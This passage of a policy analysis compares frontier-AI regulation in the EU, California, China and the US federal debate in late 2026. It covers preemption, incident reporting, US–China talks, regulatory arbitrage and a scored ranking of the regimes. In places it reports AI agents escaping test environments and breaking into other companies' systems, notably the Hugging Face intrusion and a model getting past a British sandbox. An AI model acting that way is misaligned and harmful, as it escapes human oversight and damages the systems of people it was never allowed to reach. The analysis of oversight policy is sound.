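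Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly once he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Wiblin notes that when Becerra welcomed the report, he mentioned standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers, but not the cap on computing power. The omission doesn't commit him to anything, but it suggests that the cap is the proposal most likely to be dropped in negotiations.

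The legislature's procedure could delay the new rules by a year. A law passed in an ordinary session in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. An urgency law takes effect on signature but needs a two-thirds vote in each house. Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats, but a few dissenters could still demand concessions. Becerra could instead call a special session, where a law needs only a simple majority and takes effect about three months after the session ends. If the session ended on 31 March 2027, the rules would take effect around the end of June.

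California's own politics could also weaken the plan. In the executive order, Newsom says that 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based in the state, which gives California unusual power over the industry but also an unusual amount to lose. Legislators have already dropped audits from one bill, SB 53, and much of the current plan's momentum comes from a few months of alarming incidents.

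### One national standard or working state laws

Supporters of preemption argue that fifty sets of rules would burden companies and slow American AI down. Slaughter and May's October interview with American lawyers cites more than 1,800 AI bills in 46 state legislatures by July 2026. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer and Communications Industry Association, told a panel on 1 December that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it, Keith reports. He expects the cost to fall hardest on small firms, some of which might withdraw from difficult states. Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom points out in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) that delay makes a single standard harder to achieve, because each new state law is one more that Congress would have to displace.

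These complaints are reasonable for consumer law but don't apply well to frontier models. The state frontier laws cover a handful of very large companies, and California, New York and Illinois use almost the same definitions. A developer that meets New York's incident-reporting deadline will normally meet California's longer one too. OpenAI itself argues that the three laws show a consensus that Congress should copy, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". If the laws are that similar, complying with all three cannot cost much more than complying with one.

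The argument for a national rule is much stronger if states can shut models down. If Californian officials halted a popular model, hospitals and businesses in the other 49 states could lose it too, though voters there had no say in choosing those officials. The federal government also has classified knowledge of weapons that no state has. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah who opposes broad preemption, told the same panel that catastrophic risks crossing state lines are a federal matter.

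The main objection to preemption is that it could remove state laws before the federal regime replacing them is able to function. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, examines OpenAI's blueprint clause by clause in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). She observes that Congress can override state laws with a single sentence, while the evaluation methods, definitions and qualified assessors needed to replace them may take years to develop. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident.

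The FRONTIER Act has this problem in a milder form. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write three sets of rules, including the minimum content of safety frameworks and the licensing of evaluators. The evaluators would then need licences, staff and contracts. If courts read Section 9 as displacing SB 53 from the day of signature, California could not sue a company that broke a promise in its published framework during those months. The officials writing the rules would also belong to an administration that has rejected calls for more oversight. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation makes a broader version of this argument in MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*, calling state lawmakers a backstop during two decades in which Congress stalled.

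Congress could avoid the gap by ending each state duty only when the matching federal one is in operation. Trahan's rewrite instead uses floor preemption, which makes the federal rule a minimum and lets stricter state laws remain in force. That protects more, but somebody has to decide which law is stricter. Suppose a state requires reports within 48 hours but only from companies with more than $500 million in revenue, while the federal law allows 15 days but covers every frontier developer. Each is stricter in one respect. Courts could keep the state's deadline and the federal coverage, since a company can comply with both.

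For disclosure, audits and incident reports, a federal minimum seems better than a single national rule. The extra cost to companies is small, and states can keep responding while Congress is deadlocked. Emergency orders are different because federal and California officials could give one company contradictory instructions about the same model. For those orders, it would make sense for a federal decision to prevail, provided that a federal official had actually made one.

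### The EU: a delay that spared frontier models

The Digital Omnibus moved the start of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products already covered by their own EU safety rules, the start moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The National Law Review reported both new dates when the regulation took effect. The Omnibus did not change the duties for general-purpose models or the Commission's powers to enforce them.

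In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Mistral and Airbus, called for a two-year pause that would also have covered the duties on general-purpose models. The Commission refused, and those duties began on schedule the following month.

The difference arose because the European standards bodies had not finished writing the harmonised standards that companies were supposed to follow to show that their high-risk systems complied. Providers of general-purpose models already had the Code of Practice. European legislators therefore faced the sequencing problem that Khan describes, and they postponed the start date but kept the law.

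The Omnibus also shows how fast the EU can amend the Act. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and it was in force eight months later. A second amendment could change the rules on frontier models, but only the Commission can propose one, and it would need majorities in the Parliament and among the member states. No single government can repeal the rules, whereas a new majority in California could repeal SB 53.

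The Commission could weaken the rules more easily by enforcing them lightly than by seeking to amend the Act. In August 2025, Trump threatened to impose tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies, and nearly all the providers facing the Act's strictest obligations are American. A Commission worried about trade could accept thin safety reports or let investigations stall, and outsiders would struggle to notice.

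### China: an unwritten law and a yearly rewrite

China's cabinet, the State Council, listed a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024. It dropped the law from its 2025 plan, which mentioned only legislative work on the healthy development of AI. In November 2026, Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, announced that legislation was speeding up.

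Wang gave no date or text for the legislation, and the Chinese word he used for it can mean a series of regulations as well as a single statute. According to ifeng.com, he said the government intends to support the supply of data, computing power and algorithms, regulate important uses, and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. Transition periods and sector-by-sector "sandboxes", in which companies can try products under relaxed rules, would ease the burden. Officials would regularly review the rules and revise outdated ones. The NDRC's main job is economic planning, and his remarks read like a plan for growing the industry safely. His call for companies to disclose safety incidents comes closest to addressing catastrophic risk.

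China's existing rules are not threatened by hostile courts or a change of ruling party, but officials can still soften them. In 2023 the CAC's first draft of the generative AI measures required providers to guarantee the accuracy of their training data. The final version, issued three months later, required only that they take effective steps to improve that accuracy, and it added the exemption for AI that companies do not offer to the public.

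TC260 has published a new version of the Governance Framework every September since 2024, so it can respond quickly to evidence. Version 3.0 addressed escapes from test environments two months after the Hugging Face intrusion. California will need until at least mid-2027 to change its law in response to the same events, and the EU has no amendment under way.

The yearly revision creates problems for companies and for safety. A developer that organised its risk assessments around version 2.0 had a year before the text changed, which is a poor basis for building a testing laboratory or hiring specialists. TC260 can also remove a passage as easily as it added one. No statute requires it to keep the warnings about loss of control, and no company or citizen could sue if the 2027 edition left them out.

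Standards based on the Framework are harder to withdraw, but they lock in the thinking of a particular year. If the Framework's account of agents keeps changing as quickly as it has since 2024, the planned mandatory standard for agents may require companies to protect against the previous year's failures while following the latest warnings remains optional.

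## Convergence between the regimes and ways around them

Since 2024, official texts in the EU, California and China have come to name many of the same dangers. Companies in the three places have converged less on how to handle them, and almost no specific measure is mandatory in all three.

Regimes converge in concern when their texts name the same risk. They converge in method when companies address it with the same kind of work, such as capability tests, a written safety framework or incident reports. They converge in obligation when the law in each place requires companies to do the same thing.

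### Concern

Loss of control is the clearest case of shared concern. On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, urged particular vigilance over frontier models that bypass sandboxes and attack real systems, Channel NewsAsia reported. On 18 November Newsom released the proposal to let California halt a model that threatened to escape human control. A day later Xi Jinping told Trump in Shenzhen that their countries should ensure that AI always stays under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

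The agreement is weaker than the shared phrase "loss of control" suggests, both because Chinese texts use the phrase in two senses and because the Chinese and US governments also fear each other's models. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. American officials have complained about Chinese AI tools in cyberattacks. A government that mainly fears a rival's models has as much reason to restrict chips as to agree on common safety rules.

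### Method

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for severe risks, more than a year before the Code of Practice and SB 53. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards for risk management. All five have the same general structure: a list of critical risks, thresholds, evaluations, and decisions on safeguards and release. They differ in who makes those decisions, and they often don't explain why the company chose a threshold or how a test result translates into the likelihood and severity of harm. Two companies can therefore both report that a model is below the threshold even though the levels of risk are quite different.

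METR's template for a hypothetical developer illustrates how one document could serve both Europe and California. A key marks which passages come from the Code, which from SB 53 and which from neither. The August 2025 edition drew mainly on the Code. METR added the Californian requirements in November, after Newsom signed SB 53, and the table of contents hardly changed. The most substantial new heading covers risk reports on internal use. A company that follows the Code has apparently done most of what SB 53 requires, but the reverse is not true, because SB 53 has no rule on manipulation or safety margins.

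OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* takes this approach and is built on the Code's four risk categories, including the one that California leaves out.

International standards connect the regimes more weakly. ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies it to AI, provide a common vocabulary, but they contain little about dangerous capabilities, and ISO normally reviews its standards only every five years. China has adopted ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems, as a recommended national standard. A Chinese company and an American one could both be certified under it even if only one had ever tested whether its models give help with pathogens.

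Chinese laboratories have begun to publish frameworks too. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI issued one in July 2025, and the laboratory then used the framework's "red lines" in its tests. DeepSeek published a three-level policy in December 2026. These are only two documents, and Z.ai, which was among the 16 companies at Seoul under its earlier name Zhipu, still had no published framework in June 2026.

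### Obligation

The American state laws impose nearly identical obligations. Once the laws in New York and Illinois are fully in force, a large developer that fails to publish a safety framework will break the law in three states. The differences are mostly extra duties, such as New York's shorter reporting deadline and the Illinois audits.

European and Californian rules differ more than the similar documents they produce suggest. California law requires large developers to have a safety framework, whereas in the EU only signatories of the Code have committed to writing one. Article 55 of the AI Act doesn't mention such a document, so Meta, which has not signed the Code, could meet its duties with evidence organised differently. The incident rules overlap only partly. If an escaped agent disabled a hospital's network and a patient died, the developer would have to report it to both the AI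 Office and Cal OES. If the same patient died because a model gave bad medical advice, the EU rules could still require a report, but California's probably would not. In China, the duty to report the network failure would fall first on the hospital.

SB 53 has a narrow provision for recognising other governments' rules. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will comply with the federal requirements instead, and any breach of them becomes a breach of SB 53. The provision does not cover safety frameworks or foreign rules, so reporting an incident to the AI Office does not satisfy the Californian duty. Cal OES currently has no obvious federal rule to designate.

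China has no binding duty on catastrophic risk that matches any of these. Its planned mandatory standard for agents could create the first, at least for agents that stray from their users' intentions.

### The US–China dialogue and the incident channel

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during an eighth round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and US treasury secretary Scott Bessent chaired it, United Daily News of Taiwan reports in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Both men also negotiate on tariffs, so a trade dispute could easily delay talks about AI agents that escape human control.

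Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold another exchange in November. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), while Beijing called them the China-US AI Dialogue. According to Xinhua, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said afterwards that the UN should play the central role in governing AI but that China was willing to keep talking with Washington.

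The leaders left the details for later. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who wanted to know whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would be on each end of the channel. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), an account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposes that the November talks start by defining "major risk" and serious loss of control. The two sides would then settle which events to report, how quickly, and what happens if a government fails to report. These priorities are sensible, and they show how little the first round had settled.

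Bessent set out similar aims before Trump's trip to China in November. He wanted to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and keep human judgment in command. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, he also wanted to establish a direct channel for serious incidents. United Daily News reported that both governments had confirmed 27 November for the next dialogue.

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions, but TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how this would work or who would monitor it. China's account was more cautious, mentioning human control of AI in general but no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.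 The same article notes that Biden and Xi had already agreed in 2024 to keep decisions on nuclear weapons under human control.

There appears to be no public report that the 27 November dialogue took place or that the governments have agreed on a text for the incident channel. On 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri suggested in the Chinese business magazine Caixin that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida in December.

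The Hugging Face intrusion shows what such a channel would have to handle. Suppose agents from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese power company. The company would have one hour to tell the Chinese authorities, who could then ask American officials whether the United States was attacking them. The officials might not know where the intrusion came from. OpenAI traced the July intrusion to its own agents a week after it ended, and no federal law requires a laboratory to report such a discovery. The channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but for the first few days American officials could say only that they had ordered no attack and were asking the companies.

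California state senator Jerry McNerney told Yuyuan Tantian that federal cooperation might be slow and that the state could go first in building trust and institutions. The US Constitution bars states from making binding agreements with foreign powers without the consent of Congress, but California has signed non-binding climate memoranda with Chinese authorities and could do the same for testing methods. Incident reports would be harder to share, because SB 53's provision on sharing them doesn't mention foreign governments.

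### Regulatory arbitrage

Regulatory arbitrage means arranging where or how an activity takes place so that a lighter rule applies, while the activity and its dangers stay much the same. Removing hacking material from a model's training data to avoid a licence doesn't count, because it reduces the danger. Smuggling chips doesn't count either, because it breaks the law.

| Route | Documented case or only an incentive? | What blocks it |
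|---|---|---|
| Withhold or delay a release in the EU | Documented, but over privacy and competition rules | Loss of European sales |
| Keep a model internal | Common practice; no known case with avoiding safety rules as the motive | SB 53 covers internal use; the EU position is disputed; China exempts it |
| Stay under a compute or revenue line | Only an incentive | The Commission can designate smaller models; California cannot |
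| Train abroad | Documented, to get around American chip controls | New US rules, if officials enforce them |
| Serve foreign users from home | Documented in a privacy case | The AI Act applies wherever the provider is based |

In the best-known European case, Meta said in July 2024 that it would not release its multimodal Llama models (which handle images as well as text) in the EU, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its licence then withheld the models from individuals and companies based there, but let Europeans use products that other companies had built with them. Meta's dispute with regulators was mainly about training on personal data, and the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models had not yet begun to apply. The same arrangement would be less useful for avoiding the Act, because the companies building those products could now become the model's provider.

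Apple also held back its AI features in the EU in 2024, citing competition law, and launched them there the following spring. No company is known to have withheld a model because of the duties on systemic risk. A short delay would do a developer little harm, though. It could release a model in the United States and finish its European paperwork over the following month, while American customers encountered the first problems.

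Withholding a model from the EU also does little to protect Europeans. The developer avoids the evaluation and the safety report, but criminals in another country could still use the model to attack a hospital in Lyon.

A company that keeps a model internal loses the revenue from selling access, but it can still sell what the model produces. A laboratory might use an unreleased model to write commercial software or design drugs. The AI Office could argue under Recital 97 of the AI Act that the model is essential to a product and therefore covered. The laboratory would answer that its customers bought a drug, not a model. The unreleased research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face shows that internal models can be dangerous. However, OpenAI was testing that model, and nothing suggests that the company withheld it to avoid a rule.

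Chip companies have shown that they can design products to fall just under a legal threshold. After the United States restricted exports of Nvidia's A100 processor in 2022, Nvidia sold China the A800, a version with slower links between chips that fell below the limit. Nvidia would otherwise have lost its Chinese sales of the chip, whereas a developer whose model exceeds SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations only has to produce some documents and reports. The incentive to stay below that threshold is therefore much weaker, and no developer is known to have cut a training run short to do so. The incentive would grow if legislators also required licensed evaluators and allowed shutdown orders above the same threshold.

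A developer that serves foreign users from its home country can argue that foreign law does not apply to it. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority questioned DeepSeek about its use of personal data. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority disagreed and ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek could make the same argument to the AI Office, but it would be weak because the AI Act covers any provider that places a model on the EU market. Enforcing the Act would be harder than rebutting that argument. Officials can put pressure on app stores and European customers, but a fine would have little effect on a company with no assets in Europe, and DeepSeek's older open-weight models would remain on users' machines.

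Chinese law leaves the same route open, because the Interim Measures exempt companies that serve only foreigners. The start-up behind the AI agent Manus, which has Chinese founders, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and did not offer the product in China. Press reports mostly linked the move to American investment limits and access to chips. The case shows how easily a company can have its users and engineers in different countries, but not that Chinese safety rules drove it away.

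### Chinese training on foreign computers

The best-documented workaround is Chinese developers' use of data centres abroad. American export controls limit the chips that companies may sell to China. According to TechRadar, Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip that Chinese buyers can get under licence. A Chinese company could instead rent better chips in Southeast Asia, send its training data there and bring the trained parameters home. Press reports in 2025 named Alibaba and ByteDance among the companies training models in the region, and described engineers flying to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives.

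The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that rented overseas data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and chip smuggling another 7%, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. The effect of the restrictions depends on enforcement, and China's Commerce Ministry says they violate understandings between the two countries' leaders.

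Renting chips abroad gets around export controls but not the safety rules. SB 53 and the AI Act do not depend on where a developer trains its models, and a Chinese chatbot needs the same filing whether its developer trained it in Malaysia or Hangzhou. More computing power could bring Chinese developers under stricter rules. Their largest training runs are estimated at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a fivefold increase would take them to California's threshold.

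While a model is being trained abroad, its parameters and checkpoints sit in a third country, where thieves might reach them and where Chinese, EU and US officials cannot easily inspect them. China's draft export controls cover source code and checkpoints, so a developer could need a licence to send these to a foreign data centre. If Washington stopped Chinese laboratories from training abroad, it would slow some of them and push others towards domestic chips. It would also lose a chance to require foreign data centres to check which customers are running very large training jobs.

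### Whether practice moves up or down

Columbia law professor Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread without a treaty. A company that cannot afford to leave the European market may follow EU rules everywhere, because one version of a product costs less than two. The effect is strongest when the company cannot easily split the product by region.

A company that tests whether a model can help with pathogens for the AI Office can use the result everywhere, because it doesn't depend on where the model is sold. Reports, customer checks and release dates can easily differ by region. OpenAI's use of the Code's four categories is consistent with EU rules influencing what companies do elsewhere, but companies had promised frameworks at Seoul before either law existed, so the similarity may mean that legislators copied the companies. Stronger evidence would be a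 practice that no company followed until the Code called for it, and that then appeared in models sold only in the United States.

Others expect rivalry to lower standards. Trump told the APEC summit in November that the United States opposed "globalist" regulation or anything else that could control or restrain superintelligence, Interfax-Ukraine reported. The state-run China Daily called the September appeals by Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk to moderate frontier development a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to Channel NewsAsia. Each side can treat the other's calls for caution as a competitive move, which can block an agreement even if both are sincere. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, suggests in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two governments may prefer to start with easier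 subjects such as farm trade.

Rivalry has not always prevented regulation. In 2023 Chinese companies delayed chatbot launches for months while the CAC finished its rules, even though they were trying to catch up with OpenAI. California, New York and Illinois all added duties while Washington was warning about competition with China. But these duties place little burden on the companies. When restraint would mean losing a lead, companies have backed away from it, as four American laboratories did when they weakened or dropped their promises to pause.

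Both predictions can therefore be right about different duties. Cheap duties, such as writing a framework or running a test, can spread from the strictest market, while expensive ones are under constant competitive pressure. The duty most exposed to that pressure is the Code's rule that a signatory may not release a model whose risk it considers unacceptable. A company that obeyed it could lose months of European sales to a competitor that had tested a similar model and set a higher limit on acceptable risk.

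## The arguments for each regime as the best placed

Which regime is best placed to govern frontier models depends on what matters most, because a government can be well placed in one respect and badly placed in another. California's capital is a 90-minute drive from the Bay Area, where most of the leading American laboratories are, but state officials cannot stop a model without going to court. The Cyberspace Administration of China can suspend a chatbot on its own authority, but it has no power over the American companies that lead the field.

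### Five criteria and their weights

Most of the disagreement comes down to five criteria:

- reach: whether the rules cover the leading developers, including the models they have not released;
- binding duties: whether the law makes developers look for catastrophic risk and reduce it;
- checking: whether officials can test what companies tell them;
- stopping: whether officials can halt a model, and how quickly;
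- staying power: whether the rules will survive elections, lawsuits and lobbying.

The scores below are rough judgements of the law in force in early December 2026, from 0 (nothing) to 3 (strong).

| Criterion | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Binding duties | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Checking | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Stopping | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Staying power | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Total with equal weights | 11 | 8 | 6 |

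The EU comes first if all five criteria count equally. California overtakes it only if reach counts more than four times as much as each of the others. If reach counts five times as much, for example, California scores 20 points (3 × 5 + 5) and the EU scores 19 (2 × 5 + 9). China comes first only if the power to stop a model counts more than six times as much as each of the other criteria.

Those weights are lopsided, but the scores could also change. Someone who mainly fears models that laboratories don't release would give the EU a lower score for reach, because lawyers can dispute whether the AI Act covers such models. If that score falls from 2 to 1, California ranks first whenever reach counts more than twice as much as the other criteria. Adding up the scores also overrates China, because the power to stop services is no use against a model that Chinese law doesn't cover.

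### The case for the EU

The case for the EU is based on the text of the AI Act and on claims by Commission officials such as Virkkunen. Its premises are that the EU has the broadest binding duties on catastrophic risk, that the Commission can enforce them with measures as strong as withdrawing a model, and that the European market is too valuable for companies to leave.

The duties are broad, but some depend on unsettled definitions. The reporting duty in Article 55 depends on one such definition, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a registry of software packages, and has not said whether it told the AI Office about the breach of the Australian health portal. Legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. LawAI recommends that officials interpret the duty according to its purpose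 and give companies stronger incentives to report voluntarily. Both changes look possible without a new law, so this objection is serious but can be resolved.

The Commission's power to withdraw a model from the market, which it has not yet used, is harder to defend as an answer to catastrophe. It is a good remedy for a product that keeps causing harm in Europe, but it does nothing against an agent that has escaped from a server in another country.

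Bradford's "Brussels effect" supports the third premise by giving a reason to expect that companies will carry European practices elsewhere. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, published the view that Europe has almost no frontier companies and that this shows the risks of over-regulation, made worse by scarce venture capital. The AI Act can't have caused the shortage, because its duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025, when American companies had been ahead for years. But the shortage still hurts the regulator, because fewer people in Europe have trained a frontier model and might join the AI Office, and the companies it supervises can treat Europe as a sales region.

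The argument for the EU would weaken most if a court ruled that its duties begin only when a company places a model on the market. The EU's duties, the strictest of the three regimes, would then not have applied to the unreleased model behind most of the damage at Hugging Face.

### The case for California

Wiblin argues that California's government could matter more than any other in the world if AI is developing very fast. He thinks AI systems might be able to do essentially all the work of building their successors by the summer of 2027, after which progress could run two to twenty times as fast as now. Rules to slow that down would have to be in place within three to six months, or nine at most. He argues that California is the most likely to manage this because it can act before Congress, Washington is unlikely to override it, and the companies can't move their researchers elsewhere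 in a few months.

Nearly all of these arguments depend on the forecast. Tam, in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, notes that the likelihood and timing of the most serious risks remain uncertain. If the change takes five years, Congress and other governments will have time to legislate, and companies to open laboratories in Texas or London. Wiblin adds that Californian law can, within limits, cover companies that merely do business in the state, which would help, though a court would have to settle how far the law reaches.

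California may also be too slow for Wiblin, who advocates for it. If a special session ended in March 2027, new rules would take effect around the end of June, about seven months after he wrote. That is later than his three-to-six-month window but just inside the outer limit. The state would then still have to license evaluators and hire people to read their findings.

Wiblin's second reason is that Washington is unlikely to interfere, but he himself expects lawsuits, and Congress might also strike a bargain. Juan Londono of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) that any bill must survive a presidential veto, which favours light-touch federal regulation. Such a deal could easily include some limit on the states.

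Other critics object to one state deciding for the whole country, even if it decides well. In testimony for the hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, Thierer told Congress that California and New York should not dictate national policy. He argued that states are supposed to be laboratories whose experiments others can decline to copy, and that this stops working when one large state's rules bind every company. The Civitas Institute argues that if California's legislators defined their terms badly and regulated "world models", which simulate physical surroundings, as if they were chatbots, people in other states could lose safer self-driving cars.

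Polling weakens this objection a little. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. But people in other states can want safety rules without wanting Californian officials to control them.

California is also a model for other governments, and Ziosi and colleagues stress this influence more than the state's own powers. They call SB 53 a critical first step and hope its results will inform federal policy. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* shows that the frontier provisions in the June draft of the Great American AI Act closely track SB 53 and its New York and Illinois counterparts. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks and lists bills in Michigan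 and Massachusetts. But other states copy SB 53's weak parts too, including its narrow definition of an incident.

California's current law is strong on reach and little else. The November proposals would strengthen it by putting the burden of proof on the companies and letting a court make demonstrated compliance a condition of developing further models. If the legislature enacted them all, California might score 3 each for reach, duties and stopping, 2 for checking, and 1 for staying power because of the lawsuits. Its total would be 12, against the EU's 11. Wiblin's argument therefore mostly supports a law that does not exist, and an injunction in the summer of 2027 would weaken his argument more than anything else. Even a suit that California eventually won could last longer than the period he is worried about.

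### The case for China

The argument for China starts from the regulatory system it already has. Madeline Carr, a scholar of cybersecurity and international politics, pointed in October 2026 to its oversight, filing procedure and standards. A Lawfare article reports that more than 700 large generative models had completed filing by the end of 2025, and that products must display their filing numbers. The article uses this to counter Americans who claim that China is racing ahead unencumbered, which is a narrower point than that China should lead.

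The 700 filings are impressive evidence of administrative capacity, and neither the EU nor California has run anything on that scale for AI models. But they are weak evidence of how thorough each review is, and the standard assessment leaves out weapons knowledge.

China's other advantage is speed. Sheehan and Singer do not argue that China is the best placed, but they expect its system to turn guidance into binding standards much faster than the American one. Four months after the first Governance Framework was published, TC260 released a draft map of the standards needed for it. The standards that followed within the year included rules for labelling AI-made content, an established interest of the regulator. Sheehan and Singer also judge that China gives development more weight than risk, in rhetoric and in practice. A fast system with those priorities may produce many standards before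 it produces one on weapons.

The hardest problem for those who favour China's regime is its limited reach. Its rules do not cover any of the five leading American developers, and they exempt models that Chinese laboratories use internally. But Beijing is arguably better placed than anyone else to address the danger from open-weight models, because Chinese companies publish many of the most capable ones and only the Chinese government can easily require a test before release. So far it has proposed an automatic export licence for open releases, with no test for dangerous capabilities.

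This case depends partly on whether Moonshot's Kimi K3 had completed its filing in China when it got past a British test environment in August 2026. If it had, China's review had cleared a system with the behaviour that TC260 warned about a month later.

### The case for a wider authority

Some of the most prominent people in the debate think none of the three regimes can address catastrophic AI risk on its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argues that companies must slow the development of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. According to the Indian news agency ANI, the essay's three steps are outside evaluators inside the laboratories, industry coordination on pace, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the first, and would accept limits on the rate of progress only if they bind the whole industry.

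Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun similarly said that no single country or company could develop effective solutions on its own, and he wanted the United Nations to play the main role, according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). US state politicians who have written their own frontier rules also want federal ones. CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* reports that Illinois state representative Daniel Didech would prefer a robust federal law on catastrophic risk to fifty state laws, and that Governor Pritzker wants a federal law to build on what the states have done.

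The premises of this position are that progress has to slow, that nobody can slow it alone, and that Congress or an international agreement can bind everyone in time.

David McGarry rejects the first in *AI Geniuses Are Decidedly Not Policy And Economic Geniuses* (2026). He sees an old habit of finding evil in every invention, and recalls that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted in 2016 that human radiologists would disappear. A decade later, they are working in record numbers. Hinton's error is a fair warning about confident forecasts from AI researchers, including Wiblin's for the summer of 2027, but it does not explain away events that have already happened, such as agents breaking into another company's servers.

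McGarry also thinks the second premise serves the companies that hold it. Following David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, he writes that industry-wide rules would protect Anthropic's market share. White reports in *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers* that OpenAI and xAI also backed Amodei's proposal. One would expect their support if the critics were right, but also if the danger were real. The charge of self-interest is stronger against limits on pace than against outside evaluators. Limits on pace tend to keep companies in their present order, while outside evaluators mostly cost money, which large companies have.

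The third premise is the weakest. A Senate bill needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Wiblin considers that probably achievable for AI, but overriding a veto is much harder. He therefore suggests attaching AI rules to bills that Congress has to pass, and starting with measures that might win support from both parties, such as whistleblower protection, incident reports to Congress and kill switches. In September, Trump dismissed the warnings about AI as a "global warming scam". CSIS finds that governments' AI meetings abroad have turned from safety to sovereignty, investment and adoption. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to greet another tree.

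Supporters of a federal law also disagree about its form. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do net harm because it would override so many state laws. Bullock (2026) wants Congress to fix the bill rather than drop it, as he writes in *Congress Should Do Something*. Keith reports that Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator who would leave catastrophic risk to the federal government, plans to reintroduce his own state bill in the meantime and says that three years without state action is "a lifetime in AI".

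Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue for a new expert agency in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*. They say the government has been relying on laws written for other purposes, including the export controls that took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline and that officials lifted after informal negotiations. Their diagnosis also gives reason to doubt how much a federal statute would achieve at first. In *What Should Be Done*, a June essay in Hyperdimensional, the former White House adviser Dean Ball writes that he knew of no one in the administration with frontier AI experience. Officials had hired a new head for CAISI, the federal testing centre, and fired him within days. Its staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the crisis over Mythos.

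The Fable episode is the best evidence against the view that one government can't act alone, since a single American directive took the model offline worldwide. How much it weakens that view depends on how long such a block would matter. Mint's *America should not imprison frontier AI* says Chinese models are months behind American ones and expects restrictions to gain months, or a year at most. If the gap widened to several years, Washington could do alone much of what Amodei and Guo say needs everyone.

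### Sceptics of frontier-specific law

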